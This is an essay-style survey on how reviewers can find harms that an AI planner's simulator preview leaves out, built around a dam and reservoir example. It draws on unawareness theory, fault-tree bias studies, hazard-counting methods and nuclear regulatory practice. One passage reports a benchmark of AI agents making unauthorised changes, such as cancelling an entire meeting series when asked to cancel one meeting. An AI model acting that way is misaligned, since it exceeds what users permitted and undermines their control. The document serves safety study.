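*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses a story about Sherlock Holmes to show what goes wrong. A dog barks if a human intruder comes, and a cat howls if a canine intruder comes. One night neither makes a sound, so no intruder came. Watson misses the meaning of the silence and still considers all three cases possible. He doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because one of the nights he considers possible is a night when the dog barked and he did know. The model therefore counts him as unaware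 of human intruders. This happens exactly when no intruder comes, so his unawareness and the absence of intruders are the same event in the model. The model also makes him aware of that event every night, so he is aware of being unaware of human intruders in particular, which makes no sense.

No cleverer example of this type avoids the problem. Dekel and colleagues require three things of any model of unawareness:

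1. People who are unaware of an event don't know that it has happened, and don't know that they don't know.
2. People never know that they are unaware of a particular event.
3. People who are unaware of an event are also unaware of being unaware of it.

The usual models add necessitation, the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state. Suppose a reviewer is unaware that fish might die. The reviewer is then unaware of this unawareness too, and so doesn't know that they don't know about it. But nobody ever knows about such an unawareness, so "the reviewer doesn't know about it" is true in every state, and necessitation says that the reviewer knows this. That is a contradiction, so nobody in the model can be unaware of anything. Let K(E) be the states in which the person knows event E, U(E) those in which they are unaware of it, ¬ "all states except", Ω the set of all states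 and ∅ the empty set. Then the proof fits on one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Weakening necessitation doesn't help much. It seems fair to require that people who are aware of a statement know the obvious truths about it, such as "if the fish die, the fish die". Dekel and colleagues prove that even with this mild requirement, anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

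They trace the trouble partly to using the same states as both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the person's own. If engineers have never thought of fish, the states in their minds shouldn't specify whether the fish are alive. One solution is therefore to let a statement be neither true nor false in the states a person imagines. Schipper describes several others. Fagin and Halpern had already attached to each state a list of the sentences the person is aware of, and Li starts from the questions a person can ask. In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper use several sets of states, some with a richer vocabulary than others, and a map that turns each rich state into a poorer one by dropping detail.

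The reservoir simulator fits this last design well. The rich set is the world, including its fish, and the poor set is volume and flow. The map from the rich set to the poor one is s(w), from the argument about the two dams.

In these models, one person can also know what another is unaware of, as the fisheries biologist does with the dam's engineers. In Schipper's example, the owner of a firm knows of a possible lawsuit that the buyer has never considered, the buyer knows of a possible innovation that the owner has never considered, and each knows what the other is unaware of.

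*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that Dekel and colleagues did not establish their impossibility result. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and finds that the standard models fail to represent at most one of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard model but revises necessitation. The dispute is about which mathematics to use, and neither paper gives reviewers a way to name a harm they have never thought of.

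### Putting a number on "something else"

People can know that they are unaware of something without knowing what it is, just as an editor can be sure that a long book contains a misprint without being able to point to one. Dekel and colleagues find such knowledge quite plausible, and it doesn't conflict with their conditions, which concern particular events. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo built a logic in which a person can know that they are unaware of some statement, although they can't give an example of one.

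Reviewers can know that a preview is missing something, because every simulator leaves things out. But this is as true of the preview of a harmless plan as of a disastrous one, so it gives them no reason to reject either. To use this knowledge in a decision, they need some idea of how likely an unlisted harm is. They can add an entry for "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis, to their list of possible harms and give it a probability.

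Suppose the dam's reviewers put the chance of "something else", a harm they haven't listed, at 10%. They could use river records to defend their figure for a flooded track and a biologist's survey to defend their figure for a fish kill, but they have nothing comparable for this one. It is also unclear how far they should lower it if the operators try the plan for a week and an inspector walks the river and finds nothing wrong. That depends on what share of unlisted harms the inspector would be able to see, which nobody can say without knowing what the harms are. The 10% falls to about 5% if half of them would be visible, but only to 9.5% if one in twenty would be.

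Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have a theory for inferring from people's choices how likely they think they are to discover something they can't yet imagine, and how good or bad they expect it to be. The expected severity matters as much as the likelihood, since a 10% chance of an unlisted problem is acceptable at most dams if the problem would be a nuisance, but at none if it would be a catastrophe. Such a theory can be used to test whether someone's choices are consistent, but not whether their 10% estimate is right.

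Karni and Vierø also propose a rule, known as reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep their relative odds after a discovery. Suppose reviewers think that if the farms run short, there is a 60% chance the cause will be drought and a 40% chance it will be a jammed gate at the dam. Then they hear of illegal pumping upstream and give it 20%. The rule lowers the other two to 48% and 32%, which keeps their ratio at three to two. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality. If the reviewers had instead learned about silt, which can jam gates, they should have raised the odds of a jammed gate relative to drought.

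### The car that would not start

People tend to give too little probability to "something else" when another person has drawn up the list of possibilities. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment that established this, which the three had published in 1978. They gave college students a fault tree for a car that will not start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. Under each were more specific causes, such as loose connections or a frozen choke. A seventh category covered all other problems.

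The students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and estimated how many each category caused. Some saw a tree with three of the six branches removed. The instructions told everyone that the main categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

A student whose tree has no ignition branch should count ignition failures under "all other problems". The right total for that category is therefore what students with the full tree gave it, plus what they gave the missing branches. One version left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches, so the total should have been 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8%. Students who saw this version gave the category 14%. The table also includes a second version, without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and a group of professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average.

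| Group and missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with branches missing | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students made 16% of the necessary adjustment in the first version and 28% in the second. They assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. For instance, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures from all causes less likely. A short list of harms could therefore make a plan look safer overall and make the listed harms seem to account for too much of the risk.

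Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. The mechanics did somewhat better than that description suggests, making 41% of the adjustment on a tree where the students made 16%, though only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust completely.

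The experiment compares people's estimates with one another, not with data on real breakdowns, so it can't show that 46.8% is the true figure. It does show that people failed to allow for causes they would have recognised if shown them. This is a milder problem than the one unawareness theorists study, because nearly all drivers have heard of the ignition.

Psychologists have disagreed about why people underestimate what a fault tree leaves out. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. The availability explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a missing branch brings none to mind. The ambiguity explanation is that people may remember a problem but file it under another branch. For example, if a car's fault tree has no branch for the starting system,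 they may count a faulty starter motor as an engine problem. The credibility explanation is that people may assume whoever drew the tree would have included anything important. Russo and Kolzow identified biased availability as a broad threat to judgements of likelihood, and ambiguity as adding to it.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy at a dam. If reviewers overlook the fish because nothing on the chart brings fish to mind, a prompt would help. If they assume that the engineers would have plotted temperature if it mattered, someone should remind them that the engineers built the simulator for questions about supply. Unlike the fault tree, the reservoir chart has no line for other problems and no warning that it is incomplete.

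Slovic and colleagues give reasons to doubt that experts can estimate the probability of "something else" from experience when they have no method for doing so. In one study they cite, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have an even chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. The question asked for a single number and didn't require the engineers to identify anything missing.

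### Displays that look complete

A preview could be an animation of the valley, with water pouring from the outlet and sunlight on the river, instead of a chart with two lines. Many reviewers would probably prefer the animation. In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) draw on their studies of displays for the US Navy to warn against such preferences. They define naive realism as misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. They argue that it comes from ordinary eyesight, which feels easy, accurate and complete even though the brain samples little of a scene and fills in the rest.

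In one set of tests, people identified ships and aircraft on a screen. They preferred small, realistic three-dimensional pictures and expected to do better with them, but they consistently identified plain military symbols more accurately. The realistic pictures looked too much alike, as real ships do. Three-dimensional views also made it hard to judge distances and relative positions.

Other tests concerned changes over time, which a preview is supposed to show. People watching a busy display sometimes noticed changes barely more often than chance, and they were overconfident about their ability to spot them. Smallman and St. John tried two aids. The first was an instant replay that showed recent events at high speed. It was worse than no aid because people missed new changes while they watched old ones, although many participants and many of the researchers' colleagues had predicted that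 it would be useful. The second, a plain table that automatically listed the important changes, cut response times by up to 80% and reduced missed changes to zero.

Stevens and Carlson note in *Is simpler always better?* that more detail sometimes helps people make spatial judgements and sometimes overloads them. Letting reviewers pick their own display isn't a sure remedy, because choosing well is a skill. Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012) set out to test that skill in *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*. According to *Decision making with visualizations*, they let both novices and meteorologists choose among maps that varied in realism.

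At the dam, a table of changes would have helped the reviewer who saw a flow of 15 and forgot about the farm track, particularly if it had a line for days with a flow above 12. It would not have helped anyone notice that the preview left out the fish. None of the navy studies tested whether people notice that a display lacks a quantity. A realistic animation may well make this harder, because it looks like the whole river, while a chart with two lines plainly shows only two quantities. That is a guess from the theory, and an experiment could check it by giving reviewers the same incomplete preview as an animation and as a chart.

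Research on how people judge AI-written plans is recent and points the same way, but is not conclusive. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people working with language-model agents on everyday tasks, under conditions ranging from full automation to full user control of both planning and execution. It warns that plausible plans can mislead users' trust, and that participants may easily have overlooked steps that were wrong but convincing. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared language models with conventional planning programs. A plan's correctness had the largest effect on how much people trusted it. Explanations from the language model helped people judge plans more accurately but had little effect on trust. Letting the model refine its plan showed some potential to increase trust but did not significantly improve people's judgement.

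The refinement result is the main concern here, because a reviewer who sends a plan back and gets a better-looking one may feel reassured without learning anything. But the study used planning problems with a fixed list of true-or-false facts, so a plan to fill the canal with cold water could count as correct if the list left out temperature.

### Counting hazards from the overlap between two teams

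Unaided judgement is unreliable, so a calculation would help. Ecologists use one called capture-recapture to estimate the number of animals in a population they can't see all at once. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

The same reasoning works for lists of hazards. Suppose two teams study the plan for the dam separately. One lists 24 hazards, the other lists 18, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 24, which is half. If it found half of all the hazards, its 18 are half of the total, so there are 36:

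24 × 18 / 12 = 36

Together the teams have listed 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 hazards, so about six remain that nobody has named. Reviewers who are unaware of these hazards can still estimate how many there are, but they can't describe any of them.

The estimate is rough even under ideal conditions. If the teams had shared 10 hazards instead of 12, the estimate would be 43 hazards, with 11 unlisted. If they had shared 14, it would be 31, with about three unlisted. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one hazard. "Cold water harms fish" and "perch die below the dam" could be one entry or two, and that choice changes the overlap.

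The more serious assumption is that a hazard found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, some hazards are much more obvious than others. Suppose there are 60 hazards, 20 obvious and 40 obscure, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each obvious one and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team lists 22 hazards and the two lists share 16.6. The formula gives 22 × 22 / 16.6, or about 29. Since the teams have listed about 27 between them, they will conclude that about two are missing, when nearly 33 are.

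This gets worse when the teams have the same training, because the same things are hard for both to see. Slovic and colleagues list common ways experts overlook routes to disaster. Experts forget human error, fail to see how a system works as a whole, are slow to detect harm that builds up gradually, and don't anticipate how people will respond to a safety measure, such as by building houses behind a new levee. Two teams of hydraulic engineers could share all of these habits. A hazard that neither team could have found doesn't affect either list or the overlap, so the formula can't count it, and the six don't include the dead fish if no engineer would think of fish.

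Choosing teams with different training creates the opposite error. Engineers might list 24 hazards and biologists 18, with only four in common because each group kept to its own field. The formula would then give a total of 108, which is probably far too high. This error is better for reviewers, because the combined list has 38 entries instead of 30 and an inflated estimate encourages people to keep looking. A large overlap between similar teams is not reliable evidence that the search is nearly complete, because it also appears when both teams have looked in the same places.

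Software engineers have been able to check the method because a program's defects usually turn up eventually. Several inspectors read the same document or code separately, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many defects remain. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared such estimates with the actual number of defects in inspected documents. They recommended a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but with too few inspectors, none of the models was accurate enough, and the underestimate could be substantial. Two teams, as in the dam example, are almost certainly too few. Finding defects in a text also ought to be easier than identifying effects on a river that the simulator leaves out.

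### Incidents seen only once

Operators who keep a record of past incidents can estimate something slightly different, the chance that the next incident will be of a kind they haven't seen. The method bears the names of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose the records of similar dams contain 40 incidents, and six of them are the only one of their kind. The estimate is

6 / 40 = 15%

Of the 40 incidents on record, 34 have at least one other of the same kind. The remaining six are each the only one of their kind, so each would have surprised someone who knew only about the other 39. By this test, 15% of past incidents were new, and if nothing has changed, the next one should have a 15% chance of being of a new kind.

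This is a much better basis for a figure than a reviewer's intuition, but it gives only the chance that an incident, if one occurs, will be of a new kind. If one plan in ten leads to an incident, the chance that the next plan leads to a new kind is 10% of 15%, or 1.5%. The estimate also doesn't show how much damage the unknown kinds do or how many there are, since the 15% could come from dozens of fairly rare kinds or thousands of very rare ones. It also depends on how the operators label incidents. If they record cold water and low oxygen together as "fish kills", two incidents that were each the only one of their kind become a pair, and the estimate falls to 4 in 40, or 10%.

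The calculation also assumes that future incidents will arise in the same way as past ones. An AI planner that searches thousands of schedules may break this assumption by choosing plans unlike any operators have used. A record from the years when people drafted the schedules by hand and used only the upper outlet is weak evidence about releases from the lower one.

The estimate also covers only the incidents that someone records. Operators hear when the farms run short of water or the track floods, because farmers telephone them. If nobody monitors the river, the record might contain 25 shortages and 15 floods, with no kind of incident appearing only once. The estimated chance of a new kind of incident would then be zero, even if the perch had died every summer.

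## Finding out which harms a simulator cannot show

Reviewers can learn what a simulator leaves out without waiting for incidents. They can check whether it can show particular harms before anyone carries out a plan, and they can measure things it doesn't include while the plan runs.

### Checking a list of harms against the simulator

The most direct method is to list possible harms and look for each one in the simulator. The people writing the list should finish it before they see the preview, because a chart of volume and flow could narrow their thinking, as the shortened fault trees did in Slovic and colleagues' experiment. At the dam, the people writing it might include a fisheries biologist, the farmers who use the track and the operators who work the gates.

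Reports from other deployments can add to the list. Saisubramanian and colleagues created a public repository where AI researchers can report side effects. They describe a case in South Korea in which a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and caught hold of it. The problem emerged only after the machines were in use in Asia, and designers who sleep in beds may never have thought of it.

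For each harm, the reviewers ask four questions:

1. Does the simulator have a variable that tracks the harm, or variables from which they could calculate it?
2. Can the plan's actions change that variable in the code?
3. Does the preview display it?
4. Has anyone checked the predictions against data from conditions like the plan's?

| Possible harm | Tracked? | Can the plan change it? | Displayed? | Checked against data? |
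|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms run short of water | Yes, as flow | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the river gauge |
| Farm track floods | Yes, as flow above 12 | Yes | Yes, but with no mark at 12 | Yes, with the river gauge |
| Reservoir runs dry in a drought | Yes, as volume | Yes | Yes | Only when nearly full |
| Reservoir overflows in a wet spell | Yes, as volume above 120 | Yes | Yes | Not since silt cut the capacity to 110 |
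| Cold water kills fish | No | No | No | No |
| Cold water endangers swimmers | No | No | No | No |

Only the first row is free of problems. The two middle rows show why the last question has to mention conditions, since a good record from a nearly full reservoir is weak evidence about a drought.

Answering the second question requires reading the code or experimenting with it. Suppose the engineers add river temperature to the simulator and calculate it from air temperature alone. The previewed temperature would match thermometer readings as long as the operators used the upper outlet. But the formula doesn't include the choice of outlet, so a preview of a cold release would show a warm river. This is worse than showing no temperature, because the reviewer has seen the preview match the thermometer and has some reason to trust it.

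### Where the list can come from

Nuclear engineers have a formal version of this exercise called the phenomena identification and ranking table. A panel of experts chooses an accident and a measure of its outcome, such as the highest temperature the fuel reaches. The panel lists the physical processes that could affect this measure, then ranks each one by importance and by how well scientists understand it. Engineers can then check whether their program models the important processes, and spend research money on the important ones that are poorly understood.

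The ranking depends on the chosen measure. A panel that asked which processes affect the farms' water supply would rank evaporation and silt highly and have good reason to ignore water temperature. Assessing the dam would require a separate table for each kind of harm, so someone would still have to choose which harms to assess.

When experts list the weaknesses of a model, omissions may make up a small part of the list. NRC and EPRI's *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012) records a two-day meeting on reactor risk assessments, co-run by EPRI, a research body for the electricity industry. Specialists in fires, earthquakes, shutdowns and severe accidents named 133 sources of uncertainty, sorted them by type and ranked their significance as high, medium or low. The report describes 78 of them in detail, mostly those ranked medium or high.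 Of these, 54 concern the choice of model and only six concern completeness, such as whether an assessment includes operators' attempts to restore equipment after a fire. These counts could mean that reactor assessments leave little out, or that specialists find it easier to criticise the model in front of them than to name what it lacks.

Chemical engineers often use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through a plant section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with properties such as flow, pressure and temperature. For each combination, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. For the pipe from the dam's lower outlet, "more flow" leads to the flooded track and "less flow" to dry fields. "Less temperature" means colder water, and if the team then asks what lives downstream, it will find the harm to the fish. The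 method can find this harm because temperature is a standard property in chemical plants, even if the reservoir's engineers had no interest in it.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, starts from the losses people want to prevent. The analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, they ask whether a loss could follow if someone fails to take the action, takes it in the wrong circumstances, mistimes it, stops it too soon, or continues it too long. These questions can reveal dangers that arise without anything breaking, as when two operators each believe the other has closed the gate. Opening the lower outlet in summer is an obvious candidate for an unsafe action if the list of losses includes dead fish, but the analysts may not flag it otherwise.

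A dam's owner could have separate teams apply the two methods to the same plan and compare their lists. This would show which hazards only one team found, but it would have the same weaknesses as estimates based on the overlap between lists.

Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing for models that inform public decisions. Ordinary sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to see which ones affect the result. An audit also examines the assumptions behind the model, the interests that shaped it, and whether it answers the right question. At the dam, an auditor might ask who paid for the simulator and who else its results affect. These questions could lead the auditor to the anglers and then to the fish, which varying e would never do. But an audit produces no fixed list of concerns, and two auditors may well raise different ones.

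### Submitting a plan with a known effect

Laboratories check a medical test by running it on a known positive sample. Reviewers can check a preview the same way. They choose a harm that has already happened somewhere, write two plans that differ only in the action that caused it, and run both. If the simulator uses random numbers, both runs should use the same ones, so that chance doesn't create a difference.

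The reservoir simulator fails this test for cold-water harm because its preview is the same for both outlets. If the file that describes a plan has no field for the outlet, the reviewers can't write two different plans, so they can tell before running the simulator that it can't show this harm.

*EvoSim* (2026) gives a procedure for interpreting a similar test when a simulation disagrees with measurements. The modeller applies an input whose direction of effect is clear from physics. If the output responds in that direction but by the wrong amount, a parameter may be wrong. If it doesn't respond, the equations either lack the process or contain a term for it that never affects the quantity they solve for. The modeller should inspect the equations to find out which, and not adjust the parameters until the output responds. In a reservoir simulator that includes river temperature, switching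 to the lower outlet in summer should cool the river by perhaps 8°C. A drop of 1°C would suggest a wrong parameter. The formula based on air temperature would give no drop, whatever its parameter values.

The direction of a predicted response needs checking too. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes a simulator, trained on data, that operators can use to see how a change in planned settings would affect ammonium, a pollutant, and nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. In one test period, raising the oxygen setting by 0.2 increased the predicted ammonium by 1.38 after 300 steps, and lowering it by 0.2 reduced the predicted ammonium by 1.07. Bacteria in treatment plants use oxygen to remove ammonium, so more oxygen should normally reduce it. The predicted change in nitrous oxide from the higher setting also reversed,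 from +0.21 after 300 steps to −0.09 after 1,000.

According to the paper, the direction of the response depends on the plant's operating regime, and the simulator can still help operators compare plans. Another possible explanation is that the simulator learned from periods when the control system raised the oxygen because ammonium was high. Either way, a change in the preview shows that the action is connected to the variable, but the predicted effect may be wrong.

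Known-harm tests suit harms with an established cause that a plan can include, such as a release of cold, deep water or an email to the wrong person. They can't test for a harm that nobody has seen, and they are likely to miss one that needs a rare combination of events. Passing is also weak evidence that a preview can show other harms. A preview that responds to the cold water could still ignore the low oxygen in it.

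### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

After a plan has run, reviewers can compare what happened with the preview. The quickest check in *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a guide to fitting simulators to data, is to run the simulator many times with plausible parameters and see whether the observation is within the range of results. Given the uncertainty in e, the reservoir in the original example should fall by 5.1 to 5.4 on the first day. If it falls by 7, and the gauges are working, something in the simulator is wrong or missing.

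The guide warns that this check can miss subtler discrepancies. For example, an inflow of 10, a release of 8 and a falling reservoir are each ordinary, but the reservoir simulator would never produce all three on the same day. A more thorough check estimates how probable the whole set of observations is under the simulator and compares that probability with those of the simulator's own runs.

These checks don't explain what is missing. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026), simulated orders and incoming stock differed from the real figures. A plausible explanation was that production limits not represented in the simulator had altered the orders, but the paper notes that its diagnostic does not identify the cause. At the dam, such a comparison might reveal a leak or silt build-up, but it would not reveal the dead fish.

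### Learning where the blind spots are

Outcomes are more informative if an expert judges the action itself instead of only comparing predicted quantities with measured ones. In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied how an agent trained in a simulator could learn where the simulator's omissions lead it to act wrongly. They give the example of a self-driving car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. To the car, a road with an ambulance looks the same as a road without one, so it drives on when it should pull over. A simulated state is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look like it.

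An expert who can see the whole real state gives feedback on some of the agent's states. A program estimates how reliable the feedback is, combines the labels for each simulated state and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in other states. The agent asks for help when it reaches a state that the classifier flags.

The team tried this on two simple video games with a simulated expert. In one, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit, but some fruits on one side of the screen are dangerous and the agent can't tell which. The table shows how well the classifier identified blind spots among states it had received no feedback on. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most blind spots with few false alarms. The strict expert accepts only the best action, while the lenient one objects only to serious mistakes.

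| Feedback | F1, strict expert | F1, lenient expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on the agent's action in random states | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| The expert's own action in random states | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, with verdicts where the agent would act differently | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations alone | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Corrections while the agent acts | 0.461 | 0.520 |

Random states gave the best results, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider them unrealistic because people give feedback during a task. Demonstrations were less useful because a good expert avoids danger. The expert moved away from bad fruit early, so the recordings contained little information about being near it.

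In the other game, a bird flies between pipes. Flying high is dangerous near some copper pipes, but the agent can't see what a pipe is made of. With the lenient expert, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. An agent trained on corrections scored −125 and asked 14% of the time. One trained on demonstrations with verdicts scored −373, worse than the agent that never asked. The expert had flown low near the copper pipes, and the verdicts had marked the early part of each approach as safe, so the agent flew high without asking.

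By definition, one unacceptable action is enough to show that a state is a blind spot, but however many acceptable ones are observed, a real state that looks the same could still be dangerous. Suppose the action is harmful in 2% of the real states that match a simulated one. There is a 55% chance that 30 random checks will find no harm, and it takes 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful case. Checks that aren't random can be even less informative. For example, a thousand safe releases at southern dams, where nothing lives in the channel, would not show whether a release at the northern dam is safe.

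The classifier also works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe, such as the size or colour of an ambulance. If the two dams have the same volume and flow, it must give them the same rating. But it can flag both, and a person who answers the call for help can inspect the river.

*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) no longer assumes a perfect expert. It assumes that the agent can perceive the relevant features but has learned to ignore them because they made no difference in simulation. The program searches records of people doing the task for features that help predict what people do but that the agent doesn't use. When a person and the agent would act differently, the program treats the difference as evidence of a blind spot in the agent if such a feature is present, and as human error if not. It also estimates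 where people have blind spots, so that control can pass to the person or the agent, whichever is safer.

Suppose the dam's database contains readings from a thermometer that the simulator ignores. If the operators tend to close the lower outlet when the reading is low, this method could find that temperature matters without anyone having to explain why. But it would miss the importance of oxygen if nobody had recorded anything related to it.

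*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) extended the original method and tested it with experts who made mistakes and agents that had not fully mastered the simulator. The results were as good as before and occasionally better. Imperfect demonstrations covered more varied situations, and the weaker agents identified more states as blind spots, which made them more cautious. Adding a few corrections to the demonstrations also helped. The method still assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe.

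### Comparing changes with permissions

When an agent works inside software, the system can record every change the agent makes, and reviewers can compare the record with what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks of this kind involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one example, a user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, and the agent cancels that meeting and the rest of the series.

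Each task specifies a starting state, a goal and the changes the user has authorised. A program extracts the successful changes from the agent's log and replays them on the starting state to see whether they achieve the goal. It then removes the authorised changes and a few routine bookkeeping ones. Any changes left are unauthorised. The program follows fixed rules, so the verdict doesn't depend on another AI system's judgement.

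Across 2,211 runs by 11 models, 15.2% included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The second figure includes runs on 45 tasks where the request is ambiguous, for instance because two emails match the description, and the agent should ask before doing anything. These tasks have no goal to fail, so an agent that guesses still counts as successful. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change.

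Success rates did not predict which models would stay within their permissions. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Several of the models now have newer versions, so these rates may be out of date. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the task involved linked records, such as a meeting series or a customer email with a related ticket. In a smaller trial, requiring confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71% for three models, but also lowered the share of runs that met the goal by 13 to 17 percentage points.

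People don't always agree on what a request permits. Three annotators were divided on some of the changes they examined. They reached a clear majority on 78 others, and that majority agreed with the program on 72. The overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6% if only changes visible to outsiders count.

SABench measures compliance with permissions, which is different from harm. An authorised email can cause someone days of distress, and an unauthorised comment on a ticket may do no damage. At the dam, the control system's log would record that the lower outlet released 15 a day, as the reviewer approved, but would not record any effect on fish.

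The same technique can improve a preview. If engineers run an agent's plan on a full copy of a database and list every difference, reviewers will see changes that the usual display leaves out. The preview then shows every change the simulator tracks, but it still cannot show effects on people or things that the database doesn't record.

### Measuring what the simulator leaves out

The coverage table shows reviewers where they need instruments. Before the plan starts, they can choose something to measure for each important harm that the simulator doesn't track, take initial readings and decide which reading would stop the plan. At the dam, a thermometer downstream of the outlet would detect cooling within hours, and the operators could agree beforehand to close the lower outlet if the river falls below 18°C. Counting fish takes longer but measures the harm itself.

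Fish numbers change for many reasons, so the counts need a comparison. Suppose a survey finds 200 perch below the dam before the release and 140 afterwards, while numbers in a similar stretch upstream fall from 200 to 180. Without the release, there might have been about 180 perch below the dam. The release therefore seems to have removed about 22% of them, rather than 30%, the drop in the raw counts.

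A thermometer measures only temperature, but someone who walks along the river to read it might also notice foam, a collapsed bank or a stranded canoe. Broad observation like this is one of the few ways to discover a harm that nobody has listed. Inviting anglers to report anything odd would take very little effort.

Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback on side effects can be expensive, biased or delayed. For example, a fall in the number of young fish may take years to affect the number of adults. A survey that finds dead fish also comes after the damage is done. Operators can limit the damage by starting with a release of 3 for one day instead of 15 for ten days, although a small release may not reveal a harm that appears only above a certain level.

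### How nuclear regulators deal with omissions

The NRC must make decisions using risk assessments it knows are incomplete. The guidance by Drouin and colleagues explains what a plant's owner should do when an assessment omits something that may affect a decision, such as whether to grant a request for more time to repair a safety system while the reactor is running.

The owner can first try to screen the omission out by showing that it can't matter. Sometimes this takes no calculation, as with avalanches at a plant in the middle of a desert. Saying that the plant meets its design rules isn't enough. Analysts should also walk through the plant, if it exists yet, to confirm that it matches the drawings.

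Other omissions must meet numerical limits. For example, analysts may leave out an event that could start an accident if they expect it less than once in 10 million years of reactor operation, its frequency is under 1% of the rate of core damage from internal causes, and it doesn't directly damage the core or let radioactive material bypass the containment. Each accident sequence they leave out should contribute less than 1% of the core-damage rate for its type of hazard, and all the omitted sequences together should contribute less than 5%. The combined limit prevents an analyst from splitting a 10% contributor into twenty parts and leaving them all out.

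If an omission can't be dismissed so easily, the owner can try a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome and the highest credible frequency. The analysis has to cover the whole range of possibilities, because showing that the largest possible flood is extremely rare does not rule out damage to the plant from the hundred-year flood, which is smaller but much more frequent.

Analysts also have to check old screening decisions against each new use. They may have left tornadoes out of a plant's risk analysis because barriers protect the plant from flying debris, but that reasoning fails while a barrier is out of place for maintenance.

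When an omission does matter, the owner can extend the assessment or narrow the request. An assessment that leaves out fires can still support a change that does not affect the equipment used to limit fire damage. This approach would also work well for AI planners. Until someone models cold water, the dam's reviewers could approve only plans that use the upper outlet, and a programmer could enforce this by removing the lower outlet from the planner's options.

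Owners can also offer precautions and monitoring. A fire patrol can make up for a missing fire barrier if the likely fires grow slowly, but not if the main danger is an electrical explosion. Monitoring is useful when nobody can predict the effect of a change. The owner assumes some worsening, shows that the risk would still be small, and then checks that the actual worsening is no greater than assumed.

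This needs enough data. Suppose the dam's gate fails once in 1,000 openings, and the reviewers accept cheaper maintenance on the assumption that failures will at most triple. With 100 openings a year, they should expect 0.1 failures a year if the rate stays the same and 0.3 if it triples. They could hardly tell these rates apart from a year of records, and even ten years of records would leave considerable doubt.

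NRC staff then review the application. They demand a stronger case for leaving something out when the calculated risk is close to the acceptance limit, and they are likely to reject the application if the owner hasn't justified an important omission.

The NRC relies on monitoring and defence in depth, as well as safety margins, to protect against dangers that nobody has recognised. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster. Some of these protections would also work at a dam. For example, a limit on how fast operators may change any water release could protect riverbanks, boats and fish even if the rule mentions none of them.

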